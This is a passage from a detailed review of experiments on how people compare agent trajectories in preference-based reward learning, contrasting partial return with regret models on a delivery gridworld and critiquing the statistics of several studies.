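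The advantage averages 1.7 per person, which makes a typical participant's answers five to six times more probable under regret. This is decent but far from overwhelming evidence about one person, and a good number of participants' answers could still fit partial return better. Fifty people whose answers mostly favor regret would still be strong support for it. But a few people with very large differences could also produce much of the total, and the published averages don't show which is the case.

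Cross-validation does not deal with this problem. Knox and colleagues describe no step that kept all of a person's choices in the same part, so the models were probably fitted to other answers from the people they were tested on. With only one to three fitted numbers, this can hardly have lowered the losses much. But the test measures how well a model predicts further choices by the same 50 people, not how much the gap would vary with another 50. The researchers have published the data, so others could estimate that variation by leaving out all of a person's choices at once, or by drawing repeated samples of people instead of choices.

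This problem affects the correlation test less, because each person contributed only some of their answers to each set. The researchers also drew each person's pairs at random from a pool, so people who favoured the first segment are unlikely to have happened to see the pairs in which that segment made more progress. But the p-value was still calculated as if all answers were independent, so it is probably too small.

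The size of the gap also depends on the pairs, because the researchers oversampled those on which partial return and regret disagree. Adding another 1,812 choices that both models predicted equally well would roughly halve the gap of 0.047. The loss of 0.573 therefore applies to this mixture of pairs and is not a general measure of how predictable people are.

Partial return might predict choices better than regret for some kinds of pairs. Suppose one van starts 3 moves from the destination and reaches it, while the other makes the drive in segment A and stops 3 moves short. The first collects $48 and the second loses $3, so partial return predicts that nearly everyone will choose the arrival, unless the scale is tiny. Both vans drove perfectly, so regret predicts an even split. The fitted weights predict that roughly 80% would choose the arrival, though this figure is sensitive to the rounding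 of the published weights. If it is about right, people value reaching the destination more than the regret model predicts. A data set with many more such arrivals could shrink or reverse the gap between the two models.

This doesn't undermine the correlation result, which comes from comparing pairs with the same difference in reward. Changing the mixture would change how many pairs fall into each set, but would not by itself create a relation between choices and progress.

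### Other experiments with a taught reward

No second research group appears to have repeated these tests with another game and other people. The later control groups of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide further evidence, but they come from an overlapping team and mostly from the same task. A few other studies share some features of the design.

*CRED* (2026) has a similar set-up, but it compared ways of choosing questions, not formulas for how people answer them. Its user study covered a tabletop task and a navigation task, and each person answered six preference questions per task. The instructions were meant to define the true reward, so the researchers could compare it with the reward they inferred from the answers. In the tabletop task, the median correlation between the two was 0.97 with the researchers' new way of choosing questions, and 0.75 and 0.51 with two alternatives. This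 shows that the choice of questions affects what an algorithm learns from a handful of answers.

*LESS is More* (2020) compared two choice rules against people's choices among paths in a browser study. Participants were not taught a reward, so the researchers used a control trial to measure how often people chose a path on the left over one on the right. They used that ratio to predict choices in another trial, with one left-hand path and three similar right-hand ones. If the two paths in the control trial were equally popular, the usual rule would give each of the four paths 25%, so the left-hand path would drop from 50% to 25%. The alternative rule counts similar paths partly as duplicates and would leave the left-hand path at 50%. This tests the choice rule and does not show whether progress belongs in the score.

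The model that adds the person's own estimate of future reward to the reward collected has not been tested this way either. Marklund and Van Roy used simulated choosers, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) assumes that people choose according to their formula with the logistic rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the model to future work. To test it, researchers would have to teach people the rewards and also find out what each person expects to happen after a segment ends.

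Experiments with a taught reward have therefore tested progress only through the state values at the start and end of a segment. Knox and colleagues report no loss for a model based on progress alone, or for simpler measures such as how many moves closer a van gets. It would also be strange to score segments only by the change in state value, because reaching the destination would then rank below driving away from it. When a van arrives from 3 moves away, the state value falls from 48 to 0, because there is nothing left to earn. In the regret model, the $50 reward for arriving makes up for that drop. A model of progress alone would have to treat arrival differently, for example by counting the remaining distance as zero.

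## Whether the better-fitting model recovers the reward people were taught

To compare how well the models predict choices, Knox and colleagues gave each model the taught rewards. In practice, an algorithm must infer the rewards from the choices, and the model that predicts choices better isn't necessarily better for inferring rewards.

Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. If an algorithm infers that the destination is worth $40 instead of $50, it will misjudge some pairs of trajectories, but the van should still drive straight to the destination. A reward function can also fit the choices well but get one thing wrong that makes the van drive badly, such as whether reaching the destination is worthwhile. Knox and colleagues therefore also tested how well the van drives after an algorithm has learned the rewards from people's choices.

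### From choices to a driving score

The learned reward function has six weights, enough to give one each to plain road, brick, coins, roadblocks, sheep and the destination. The algorithm adjusts them to make people's choices as probable as possible under the preference model. Each choice appears in the training data twice, once with the two drives swapped, so that their order cannot affect the result.

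The researchers then compute the best driving under the learned weights. They use value iteration, a standard method that updates the value of every cell again and again until the values settle. Where several moves are equally good, the van picks one at random. Finally, they calculate how much this van would earn on average under the taught rewards if it started from a random cell, and convert the result to a score:

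score = (return of the learned policy − return of random driving) / (best possible return − return of random driving)

The 2022 paper has only the best possible return in the denominator. This must be a slip, because the paper says optimal driving scores 1, and with that denominator it would not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the formula above. A van that moves at random scores 0, and the researchers call anything above 0.9 near-optimal. For example, if the best driving earned $40 on average and random driving lost $60, a van would need to earn more than $30 to count as near-optimal.

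A van that never finishes could lose an unlimited amount. To keep the total finite, the researchers made each reward count 0.1% less than one received a move earlier. This hardly changes the total for a van that finishes within a few dozen moves.

### Approximating regret during learning

Under the regret model, the algorithm must recompute state and action values whenever it adjusts the weights. Solving the game again each time would be slow, so Knox and colleagues used a shortcut called successor features. They stored a set of policies and recorded what an agent following each one would encounter from every cell.

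Suppose that from some cell, one stored policy reaches the destination by crossing a brick area, with 3 moves on plain road and 2 on brick. Another goes around, with 9 moves on plain road. With weights of −1 for road, −2 for brick and 50 for the destination, the first policy is worth 43 and the second 41, so the algorithm estimates the cell's value as 43. If it later changes the weight of brick to −5, the first policy is worth 37, and the estimate becomes 41. Each update takes a few multiplications and no new planning. The algorithm actually uses an average that strongly favours the best stored policy instead of the maximum, because the formula must change smoothly with the weights.

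If none of the stored policies suits the current weights, the algorithm underestimates the value of the cell, because no stored policy can beat the optimal one. To build the collection, Knox and colleagues drew random weights between −50 and 50, computed the best policy for each draw, and kept it if it was new. They stopped after 300 draws in a row produced nothing new, which gave them 70 policies for the delivery map. They left out any policy that was also optimal under the taught rewards, since a real application would not have it. This made learning harder for the regret model, so the model didn't succeed by finding the right answer among the stored policies.

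Learning with regret was still slower than learning with partial return, and it was less stable. The loss repeatedly fell and then jumped up again, so the researchers kept the weights from when it was lowest. They saw no overfitting with six weights, but they warn that a more complex reward function may require holding back some choices to check for it. They also tuned the training settings for both models on simulated choices for this same map, which they could do only because they knew the rewards.

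In larger tasks, a useful collection of policies may be hard to find. Some later methods avoid this problem by not learning a reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to contrastive preference learning, which starts from the regret model but learns a policy directly from the choices. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a preference model between partial return and regret. The model includes a version of the action value but drops some of the regret model's assumptions, which include that people know how the environment will respond to every action.

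### Results with people's choices

Knox and colleagues randomly divided the 1,812 choices into equal sets, learned a reward function from each set under each model, and scored the resulting driving. They repeated this with different numbers of sets to see how much data each model needs.

| Number of sets | Choices in each set | Near-optimal driving | p-value for the difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
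| 1 | 1,812 | Both models always | not tested |
| 2 | 906 | Both models always | not tested |
| 5 | about 362 | Both models always | 0.043 |
| 10 | about 181 | Both models always | 0.028 |
| 20 | about 91 | Regret more often | 0.007 |
| 50 | about 36 | Regret more often | 0.003 |
| 100 | about 18 | Regret more often | 0.076 |

With 181 or more choices, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The regret model scored higher on 15 of the 18 sets of this size, but the differences were small because both models scored above 0.9. With roughly 18 to 91 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, so using it could reduce the number of choices people need to make.

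The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two models' scores on the same set and gives larger differences more weight. The researchers first raised all scores below −1 to −1 so that a few very bad drives would not dominate. The result for 5 sets is weaker than its published p-value of 0.043 makes it look. Regret won on all five, but even that outcome has an exact two-sided p-value of 0.0625. The published value matches an approximation meant for larger samples. The result for 10 sets doesn't have this problem.

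These tests show that regret's lead is unlikely to be due to chance in how the researchers divided the answers. As with the prediction losses, they don't show how much the lead would vary with another group of 50 people.

### Rewards that make finishing a mistake

These results include the second-stage pairs, which the researchers added to help the partial return model. When they used only the 1,437 choices from the first stage, regret scored 0.999 and partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving. To lose that much, a van would have to keep driving for hundreds of moves without finishing, because hitting a sheep costs only $50 and ends the episode.

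This happens because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the partial return model's predictions for drives of equal length. Suppose we add 2 to the reward for every move, so that a move on plain road gives +1 instead of −1. The partial returns of segments A and B from the earlier example then rise from −3 and −2 to 3 and 4. B is still ahead by 1, so the model still predicts that 73% of people will choose it. We therefore can't use choices between three-move drives to distinguish the original rewards from the new ones.

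But the two reward functions favor opposite ways of driving. Under the original one, each extra move costs $1, so the van should finish quickly. Under the new one, arriving gives a single reward of 52, while each move on plain road gives 1. Even with the 0.1% discount, driving forever is worth about 1,000, so the best policy is never to arrive. The first-stage choices don't indicate which version is right, so the one the partial return model learns is arbitrary.

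The regret model doesn't have this problem, because its predictions depend on which actions are best. If every move earned money, arriving would be a costly mistake, and the model would predict that people prefer vans that stay away from the destination. People's choices contradict this, so the algorithm rejects the shifted rewards.

Knox and colleagues prove a more general result. If someone follows the regret model and makes an unlimited number of choices covering every possible pair of segments, any reward function that fits these choices as well as possible has exactly the same optimal policies as the original reward function. This is because a segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. The segments at the top of the person's ranking therefore identify all the optimal actions, and any reward function that produces the same ranking must have the same optimal actions.

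### Repairing partial return with early endings

The second-stage pairs in which the drives end at different times repair the partial return model. The researchers treated the time after the end as further steps with a reward of exactly zero. On plain road, a three-move drive to the destination and its two shortened versions have these partial returns:

| Drive | A move costs 1 | A move earns 1 |
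|---|---|---|
| Two moves on road, then arrival | 48 | 54 |
| One move on road, then arrival | 49 | 53 |
| Immediate arrival | 50 | 52 |

The shortest drive has the highest partial return if a move costs money, while the longest does if a move earns money. The two reward functions now predict different choices, so people's choices can show which one is wrong.

The pairs with early endings accounted for the difference. When Knox and colleagues removed only those pairs from the second stage, partial return again scored −12.7 and regret 0.999. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later had the same problem and reduced it by adding 50 artificial pairs in which one drive ended early.

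The repair assumes, without evidence from the choices, that people see the time after the end as worth nothing. Someone might prefer an early finish because the van could then start another delivery. Other researchers rescale the learned rewards, penalise large weights, or force every episode to last equally long. Knox and colleagues point out that these fixes also introduce assumptions, usually unstated, about whether finishing is good. The problem disappears if a task naturally has a fixed length, because adding a constant to the reward at each step raises every possible total by the same amount. Partial return can therefore work well in such a task but fail badly in one that ends when the agent reaches its goal.

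The repair also doesn't always work completely. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* shows that if people choose by regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return learns an estimate of each action's advantage, which would still lead to optimal behaviour if it were exact. But small errors can matter a great deal. If the estimated rewards around any loop add up to more than zero, the agent will circle forever, and if every loop adds up to less than zero, it will try to reach an ending. Early endings push the estimates in the right direction but don't guarantee the right sign.

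### How much of regret's lead reflects the way people choose

If partial return fails because the choices lack information it needs, we can learn little about psychology from its failure. Even people who chose exactly by partial return would have given first-stage answers that fit both the right rewards and the shifted ones, so the score of −12.7 isn't evidence that people choose by regret.

The same problem may explain part of the regret model's advantage in the small sets. Only about a fifth of all choices came from the second stage, so a set of 18 contains fewer than four second-stage choices on average, and not all of those involve an early ending. Some small sets probably had too few pairs with an early ending to show that moves cost money. Researchers could test this by giving every set the same number of early endings and checking whether the regret model still did better.

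Knox and colleagues removed human psychology from the comparison by simulating the choices. They generated 100 gridworlds with varying sizes, layouts and rewards. In each one, they used each preference model to simulate choices between random three-move segments, then used the same model to learn a reward function from those choices. Each model therefore described exactly how its choices were generated, except in tests where the choices contained no random errors. The table shows in how many gridworlds each model led to near-optimal behaviour.

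| Choices | Both models | Only regret | Only partial return | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 20 | 10 | 39 |
| 10 | 40 | 26 | 12 | 22 |
| 30 | 66 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 300 | 83 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 88 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

At 3,000 choices, regret succeeded in 96 gridworlds and partial return in 91. Regret was ahead at every dataset size, and the difference in scores was statistically significant at all of them except 3 choices, with and without random errors in the answers. So regret would have some lead even if each model described people perfectly. Near-optimal behaviour is also easy to reach in many of these gridworlds, since regret reached it in 51 of them after only three choices.

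The random segments included some early endings. In a further test without them, partial return did worse and regret did about as well as before. Partial return can also miss differences in reward other than the constant shift. Suppose an agent can leave a junction at once for a reward of −3 or take a detour of two moves. If each detour move has a reward of −1, the detour is better, and if each has a reward of −2, leaving at once is better. Someone who compares single moves by their reward, and never makes a mistake, prefers a detour move to the immediate exit in both cases. Only random errors could reveal the difference. Under the logistic rule, 88% of answers would favour the detour move in the first case and 73% in the second. Someone who compares the moves by regret would prefer the detour move in the first case and the immediate exit in the second.

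Regret's advantage over partial return also depends on segment length. In 30 simulated gridworlds, partial return improved as segments grew longer, probably because a longer segment includes more of the consequences of each action. With 20 moves and error-free answers, it did about as well as regret, and sometimes slightly better. The drives in the human experiments were three moves long, a length at which regret has a clear advantage.

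Still, how well a model learns depends on how the choices were made. When Knox and colleagues also had one model produce simulated choices and the other learn from them, each model learned best from its own choices, and the mismatch reduced regret's performance more than partial return's. So if people mostly added up rewards, regret should have learned poorly from their choices. Instead, it learned near-optimal driving from the first-stage choices and needed fewer choices than partial return on the full data. This is consistent with its lower loss in predicting people's choices, although the reward-learning results alone can't show how much of its lead comes from that better fit.

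### Adding only the end value, and driving on other maps

The previous tests didn't settle whether regret describes people better than partial return plus end value, which ignores where a drive began. Knox and colleagues learned rewards from the human choices under this model too, using a new random division of the data. Rewards learned with regret led to near-optimal driving at least as often, however many sets the data was split into, and also to better-than-random driving at least as often. Like regret, partial return plus end value depends on what happens after the segment, so it should be sensitive to a constant shift in the rewards, which makes it a fairer comparison than partial return alone. But "at least as often" includes ties, so this is modest support for taking the starting point into account.

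The van can drive well on one map even if the algorithm hasn't recovered the rewards. For example, the algorithm might learn a badly wrong penalty for brick, but the van would still drive well if the best routes avoided brick anyway. Knox and colleagues therefore tested the reward functions learned from people's choices on 100 other maps with the same taught rewards.

The two models did about equally well when the choices were split into 1, 2, 10 or 100 sets, and regret did better with 5, 20 or 50. With 5 and 20 sets, partial return failed to reach near-optimal driving about twice as often as regret. None of the differences was statistically significant (p > 0.2 for every number of sets). The test counted each set's average over the 100 maps as one observation, so it had little chance of detecting a difference when there were only 1, 2 or 5 large sets. There were many more observations with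 50 or 100 sets, but regret still had no clear lead. The evidence that regret learns better from few choices therefore comes from the map on which people made those choices, and may not carry over to new maps.

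## Results from later groups of participants and from changed questions

Most of the evidence that people consider more than the reward collected comes from one data set, the choices 50 people made in 2022. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tried to steer people toward particular preference models, and each of their experiments included a control group that they did not try to steer. These control groups show whether regret also predicts other people's choices better than partial return does.

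The table covers the tasks in which each move has only one possible result. It gives each model's noiseless accuracy, the share of choices that went to the segment the model scores higher.

| Control group | People | Question | Partial return | Regret | Regret's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, delivery task | 42 or 50 | Which shows better behavior? | 48.6% | 55.9% | 7.3 |
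| Training experiment, delivery task | 10 | Which path do you prefer? | 53.7% | 68.8% | 15.1 |
| Training experiment, space task | 10 | Which path do you prefer? | 60.0% | 72.9% | 12.9 |
| Question experiment, delivery task | 9 | Which path do you prefer? | 54.8% | 69.9% | 15.1 |

Regret is ahead in every group. But the first group, by far the largest, is probably not new.

### Whether the first group is the 2022 sample

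The first control group matches the 2022 sample in its total of 50 people and in its number of second-stage preferences, and has only 19 fewer preferences from the first stage. (The 2025 version of the paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gives the group's size as 50. The main text of the 2026 version counts only the 42 people from the first stage.)

This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The two groups that the researchers steered in the first experiment had 25 and 22 people in the second stage, while the control group had 8. If the researchers had recruited all three groups together, the control group would probably have been about as large as the others.

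Neither paper mentions any reuse, and some of the descriptions conflict. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that they assigned people to groups at random and no two people saw the same pair, but Knox and colleagues' participants gave 1,812 preferences over only 1,245 different pairs. The later paper also reports that the exclusion records for this experiment are lost, although the 2022 paper gives exact exclusion figures. All of this would make sense if the researchers took the control group from 2022, recruited only the steered groups later, and described the experiment loosely. Both teams have published their data, so comparing the files could settle the question.

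For now, the first row of the table should not count as a replication. If it is the 2022 sample, participants were also not randomly assigned to the control and steered groups, so the groups may differ for reasons other than the steering.

The accuracy of 55.9% also seems oddly low given the 2022 result. Regret had a loss of 0.573 on those choices, the same as a model that gives its predicted choice a 74% probability on every pair and is right 74% of the time. If regret instead predicted some lopsided pairs almost perfectly and did no better than a coin flip on the rest, about 17% of the pairs would have to be lopsided to produce that loss, and the accuracy would be about 59%. To end at 55.9%, regret would have to do worse than chance on the close pairs. Perhaps the accuracy covers only the 42 first-stage participants, or the researchers counted tied scores as misses. The figure is therefore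 weak evidence that regret barely beats a coin flip.

### Three smaller groups

The other three control groups are new. Their 29 participants came from Prolific, while the 2022 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. These groups also rule out two possible explanations for the 2022 result: the phrase "better behavior" in the question and the display of opportunity cost during practice. Regret still predicted choices better when the question was neutral and people had practised with only their score so far on the screen.

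The space task tests a second reward function. A spaceship has to reach Earth for a reward of 50. An ordinary move subtracts 5, a move into an asteroid field subtracts 15, a gold nugget adds 3, and space junk subtracts 1. The bad ending subtracts 100, compared with 50 in the delivery task. In the delivery task, a coin fully offsets a move on plain road, but here an ordinary move that collects a nugget still has a net reward of -2. This control group learned the delivery task before the space task, so they had more rules to keep separate than the other control groups. The regret model had its highest accuracy here, at 72.9%.

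The two smaller delivery groups drew their pairs from the same set of 500. Each model's accuracy differs by only 1.1 points between the two groups. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual participants in one group, though it can't show how the models would do on other pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't report accuracies for individual participants, and with nine or ten people in each group, the exact size of the regret model's lead is uncertain.

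In all three groups, both segments in a pair start in the same cell, so the choices can't distinguish regret from partial return plus end value. A model that ignores where a segment starts would have the same accuracies of 68.8%, 72.9% and 69.9%, so these results can't show whether the start value would again have a low weight, as it did in 2022.

### How ties affect the accuracies

Participants could answer "same", and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't explain how they scored this answer in calculating accuracy. The published percentages suggest that it sometimes counted as half a match. The control group of the training experiment gave 473 usable answers. The regret model's accuracy would round to 68.7% with 325 matches and 68.9% with 326, so the published 68.8% requires 325.5. In the question experiment, the control group gave 434 answers, and the published 69.9% requires 303.5 matches.

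The researchers must therefore have given half credit for some answers, most likely "same" answers, as Knox and colleagues did in their losses. But they could also have given it when the model scores both segments equally and the person prefers one.

Such ties are probably common for partial return in the newer groups, because most of their segments consist of random moves, which can double back. Suppose two vans start on plain road 6 moves from the destination. One drives three moves toward it. The other drives one move toward it, one back and one forward again. Both have a partial return of −3, so they tie on that measure. Regret favours the first van by 2, because it ends two moves closer.

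Part of regret's lead may therefore come from pairs on which the two segments have equal partial return. If half the pairs were ties and partial return got half credit for each, its overall accuracy of 53.7% would mean 57.4% on the remaining pairs. This would still count against partial return as a full account of people's choices, since it predicts an even split on ties and people would be favouring the van that made more progress. But it would be weaker evidence than people giving up reward for progress. The 2022 pairs test this better because Knox and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models predict opposite choices.

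The losses from the later experiments could be too close to the loss of a coin flip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the best scale for each model from a fixed list of multipliers. They write that the list runs up to about 1, but their formula for it stops at about 0.10. If the formula is correct, the list stops too early, because the weights that Knox and colleagues fitted for reward and end value in the delivery task were above 0.3. The accuracies are easier to interpret because they don't depend on the scale.

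### What happened when the researchers steered people

The steered groups can help explain the control groups' choices. If people already choose roughly by regret, steering them toward regret should change their choices little, while steering them toward partial return should change them a lot.

The table shows how accurately each model predicted the choices of the control group and of the group steered toward that model.

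| Method | Partial return, control → steered | Regret, control → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each segment's partial return or regret | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching, delivery task | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching, then switching to the space task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Steering people toward partial return raised that model's accuracy by 10 to 27 percentage points. Steering them toward regret had a large effect only in the first experiment, whose control group is in doubt. In the delivery task, people trained to work out the best possible final score matched regret on 75.4% of choices, compared with 68.8% for people without this training, so the training added fairly little.

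The published p-values for these accuracies don't fit the percentages. For the rise from 68.8% to 75.4%, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0025, but the same test on the published numbers of answers gives about 0.03. For the much larger rise from 60.0% to 86.3%, they report 0.049, which is far too high for groups with several hundred answers each. The tests also treat each person's answers as independent of one another. The sizes of the changes are more informative than the reported p-values.

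Participants first judged six practice pairs without guidance. The researchers then explained the rule, went through an example and gave feedback on six more pairs. They also told people how not to choose. The partial return group, for instance, learned not to base its choice on which van looked likely to earn more later. After six final practice pairs, the real comparisons began, and the researchers no longer asked which path people preferred. They asked one group which path had the highest "score so far" and the other which had the highest "biggest possible final score". The results show that people can follow such a rule, but not that they would choose it themselves.

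Even with this direct question, about a quarter of the answers in the delivery task did not match partial return. People may have made arithmetic mistakes or kept favouring progress, or the scoring could be responsible. In the last six practice pairs, everyone in the partial return group matched the rule equally often, which suggests they all got every pair right. If the researchers gave half credit for every "same" answer, even when the two scores were equal, someone who followed partial return perfectly would lose half a point on each tie. With ties on half the pairs, that person's accuracy would be 75%.

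Ties may also explain why loss and accuracy disagree in the space task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that regret fit the control group's choices better than partial return fit the choices of people taught partial return. They take this as a sign that people were already close to regret. Their comparison uses loss. By accuracy, partial return did better, with 86.3% in the group taught partial return against 72.9% for regret in the control group. On a tie, a model's loss is 0.693 whichever trajectory the person chooses, so partial return can have a high loss even when people follow it. Comparing both models within the control group gives better support for the claim that people tend toward regret.

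### Changing only the question

The question experiment is closer to ordinary data collection because the researchers taught no rule and displayed no scores during the comparisons. They proposed questions, shortlisted three for each model and chose the winners by ranked-choice voting. They chose "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. One rejected question was which path would be better if the task ended after the path. This describes partial return more exactly because it makes clear that nothing after the path counts.

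Asking about immediate outcomes raised the partial return model's accuracy from 54.8% to 65.2%. Asking about decision-making barely changed the regret model's accuracy, which was 68.7% compared with 69.9% for the neutral question. Participants seem to have treated "Which path do you prefer?" much like a question about good decisions.

But the meaning of the words may not fully explain the change toward partial return. Partial return had a slightly lower loss for the group asked about decision-making than for the control group, although that question was meant to promote regret. A more specific question may make people answer more consistently, whichever model it is meant to promote. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also judged from their plots that progress still influenced the choices of people asked about immediate outcomes.

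### Whether participants agreed with the rules

After the comparisons, the researchers asked the trained groups how often they had agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). People taught partial return averaged 4.2, while people taught regret averaged 6.3. With ten people in each group, this difference is more than three times its standard error. In the space task, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6, and this difference was also statistically significant.

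The lower rating for partial return probably doesn't reflect a general dislike of the lessons. The partial return group rated the helpfulness of the explanations in the delivery task at 5.8 on average, and the regret group rated it at 6.4, a much smaller gap. Participants could apparently find the lessons useful and still doubt that the van with the higher score so far was always better.

These ratings have two limits as evidence for regret. First, the regret group learned to compare the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the end value. They approved of looking ahead, but they never considered whether a van deserves less credit for starting in a good position. Second, the game's stated goal was to earn as much money as possible. A participant can see that the biggest possible final score fits this goal better than the score so far, even if they didn't use it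 to choose before the lessons. The ratings show which rule people endorse once they understand the game, which may differ from how they compare segments on their own.

### Learning rewards from the new answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also learned reward functions from these answers. In the first experiment, the question experiment and the space task, each model generally led to near-optimal behaviour more often with answers from people steered toward it than with the control group's answers. In the space task, this was true even for regret, whose accuracy had not improved. In the delivery task, teaching regret also helped, but teaching partial return did not. The algorithm that assumed partial return often failed with answers from both the control group and people taught partial return, at least partly for lack of suitable pairs with early endings. With larger sets of answers, this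 algorithm did better with answers from people taught regret than from people taught partial return. A model can therefore match people's choices more closely and still recover a worse reward function, so these results are weak evidence about which model people follow without steering.

### A default, or an answer to the question asked

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a "natural tendency" to follow regret. On this view, people judge how good the decisions were or where they lead, unless researchers push them to consider only the reward within a segment. The control groups, the agreement ratings and the small effects of steering toward regret in the later experiments all support this view.

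People may also have no fixed way of comparing segments and instead work out what to look at from the question, the display and the lessons. Knox and colleagues suspected in 2022 that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the interface can influence which they judge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues make a broader case about human feedback in *Position*, citing sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered without holding a real opinion, formed preferences on the spot from cues in the context, and understood the same question differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators changed their judgments when they believed their answers would train a learning system. In their own first experiment, a number on the screen seems to have changed many choices, though nobody told participants to use it.

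The two views are largely compatible, because people can have a usual way of answering a neutral question and still change it when the question changes. The results from the three newer groups make it unlikely that the regret model's earlier lead came only from the wording or from a display of opportunity cost. People who understood these games and were asked only which path they preferred usually took some account of what would come next.

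The games may have given participants a reason to look beyond the end of a three-move segment. Participants learned that the goal was to make as much money as possible, practised whole drives, and had to pass a survey that asked whether entering a costly cell could ever be a good choice. The same people might pay less attention to the future when judging a robot's movements without a final score in mind.

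For each steered group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report accuracy only for the model they were promoting. Partial return matched 65.2% of the choices of people asked about immediate outcomes, but the paper gives no accuracy for regret in that group. Calculating it from the published choices could show how strong the default is, without new participants. If regret still matched close to 70%, it would have kept its lead despite a question designed to remove it. If it matched much less than 65%, changing a few words in the question would have been enough to change which model fits better.

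## When outcomes depend on chance

In the tasks so far, each move had only one possible result, so no experiment could show whether people judged the van's decisions or their results. When chance affects the results, a good decision can end badly and vice versa, and regret and the change in expected return predict different choices.

### A lottery ticket

Knox and colleagues use buying a lottery ticket as an example of a poor decision that can have a good outcome. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with a probability of 0.005, and buying it doesn't affect what the person can earn later. The average payout is 0.5, so buying loses 0.5 on average, while not buying loses nothing.

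| | Ticket wins | Ticket loses | No ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | +99 | −1 | 0 |
| Regret | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | +99 | −1 | 0 |
| Luck | +99.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Regret is 0.5 whether the ticket wins or loses, because it depends only on what buying was worth before the draw. The change in expected return also includes luck, which is how much better or worse a step turned out than expected, so it equals luck minus regret. Because luck averages zero over many draws, the two models' scores for a ticket are the same on average but differ in any particular draw.

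If people choose between a clip of someone buying a winning ticket and a clip of someone walking past, the regret model predicts that 62% will prefer walking past. The model based on the change in expected return predicts that nearly everyone will prefer the winner. If the ticket loses, the regret model still predicts that 62% will prefer walking past, and the other model predicts 73%.

An algorithm that assumes the wrong preference model can draw the wrong conclusion from people's choices. Suppose people choose by outcome, the algorithm assumes they choose by regret, and half of the ticket purchases in the clips win. People prefer winning tickets to walking past, and walking past to losing tickets. The regret model treats winning and losing purchases as the same decision, so the algorithm finds that buying and walking past are preferred equally often and infers that they are about equally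 good. Conversely, if people choose by regret and mostly prefer walking past to a winning ticket, an algorithm that assumes they choose by the change in expected return infers that winning is slightly worse than having no ticket.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting judgments of both outcomes and decisions. In a lottery, judgments of outcomes show that winning is better than losing, and judgments of decisions show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

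### Tunnels in the delivery task

In 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added an experiment that can, in principle, distinguish the two models. They put tunnels on the delivery map. A van that enters one comes out of another, chosen at random, and the trip costs nothing. Entering is a good decision far from the destination, because the van will probably come out closer, but a bad one near it. On the map used for the comparisons, entering was optimal at the two leftmost tunnels and a mistake at the two rightmost.

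A simplified case shows how the models' predictions can differ. A van is 12 moves from its destination, next to a tunnel that works only once and has two equally likely exits, 4 and 16 moves from the destination. Driving the whole way would earn 39, while the exits are worth 47 and 35, an average of 41, so entering the tunnel is the better decision. In one clip, the van enters, comes out at the far exit and drives two moves toward the destination. In the other, it ignores the tunnel and drives three moves toward it.

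| | Enters, unlucky exit | Drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0 | 2 |
| Change in expected return | −6 | −2 |

The regret model predicts that 88% of people will choose the van that entered the tunnel, and the change in expected return predicts that 98% will choose the other van. In the actual experiment, a van that came out far away could go back into a tunnel. This limited the loss from bad luck, so the two models' scores were probably closer together than in this example.

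Each group had ten people, and each person judged 50 pairs. One group answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" For regret, the researchers again asked which path reflects better decision-making. For the change in expected return, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which they hoped would draw attention to both the reward collected and where the van ended up. The table gives the reported accuracies.

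| Question | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Which path do you prefer? | 67.8% | 65.9% |
| Which path reflects better decision-making? | not reported | 61.2% |
| Which path do you prefer to start with? | 69.4% | not reported |

In the control group, the change in expected return was ahead by 1.9 points, or nine to ten answers out of at most 500. The models can differ only on pairs in which a van enters a tunnel. If the researchers drew the pairs as in the earlier question experiment, mostly with random moves, perhaps a fifth of them included a tunnel trip. If the models favoured different vans on 50 pairs, a lead of ten answers would mean a split of 30 to 20, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. So the result is compatible with people judging outcomes, decisions or some mixture of the two.

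As in the other later experiments, both vans in a pair started from the same cell, so this small lead is no evidence that people considered the starting point.

### What the two questions changed

Neither question produced a significant shift toward its target model. Measured by loss, each group's answers fit its target model slightly better than the control group's did, but the p-values were 0.412 for regret and 0.876 for the change in expected return. Asking about decision-making lowered the regret model's accuracy by 4.7 points.

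With ten people per group, a drop of this size could easily be noise. If individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, and an experiment of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. So the results don't establish either that the question lowered accuracy or that wording has no effect when outcomes depend on chance.

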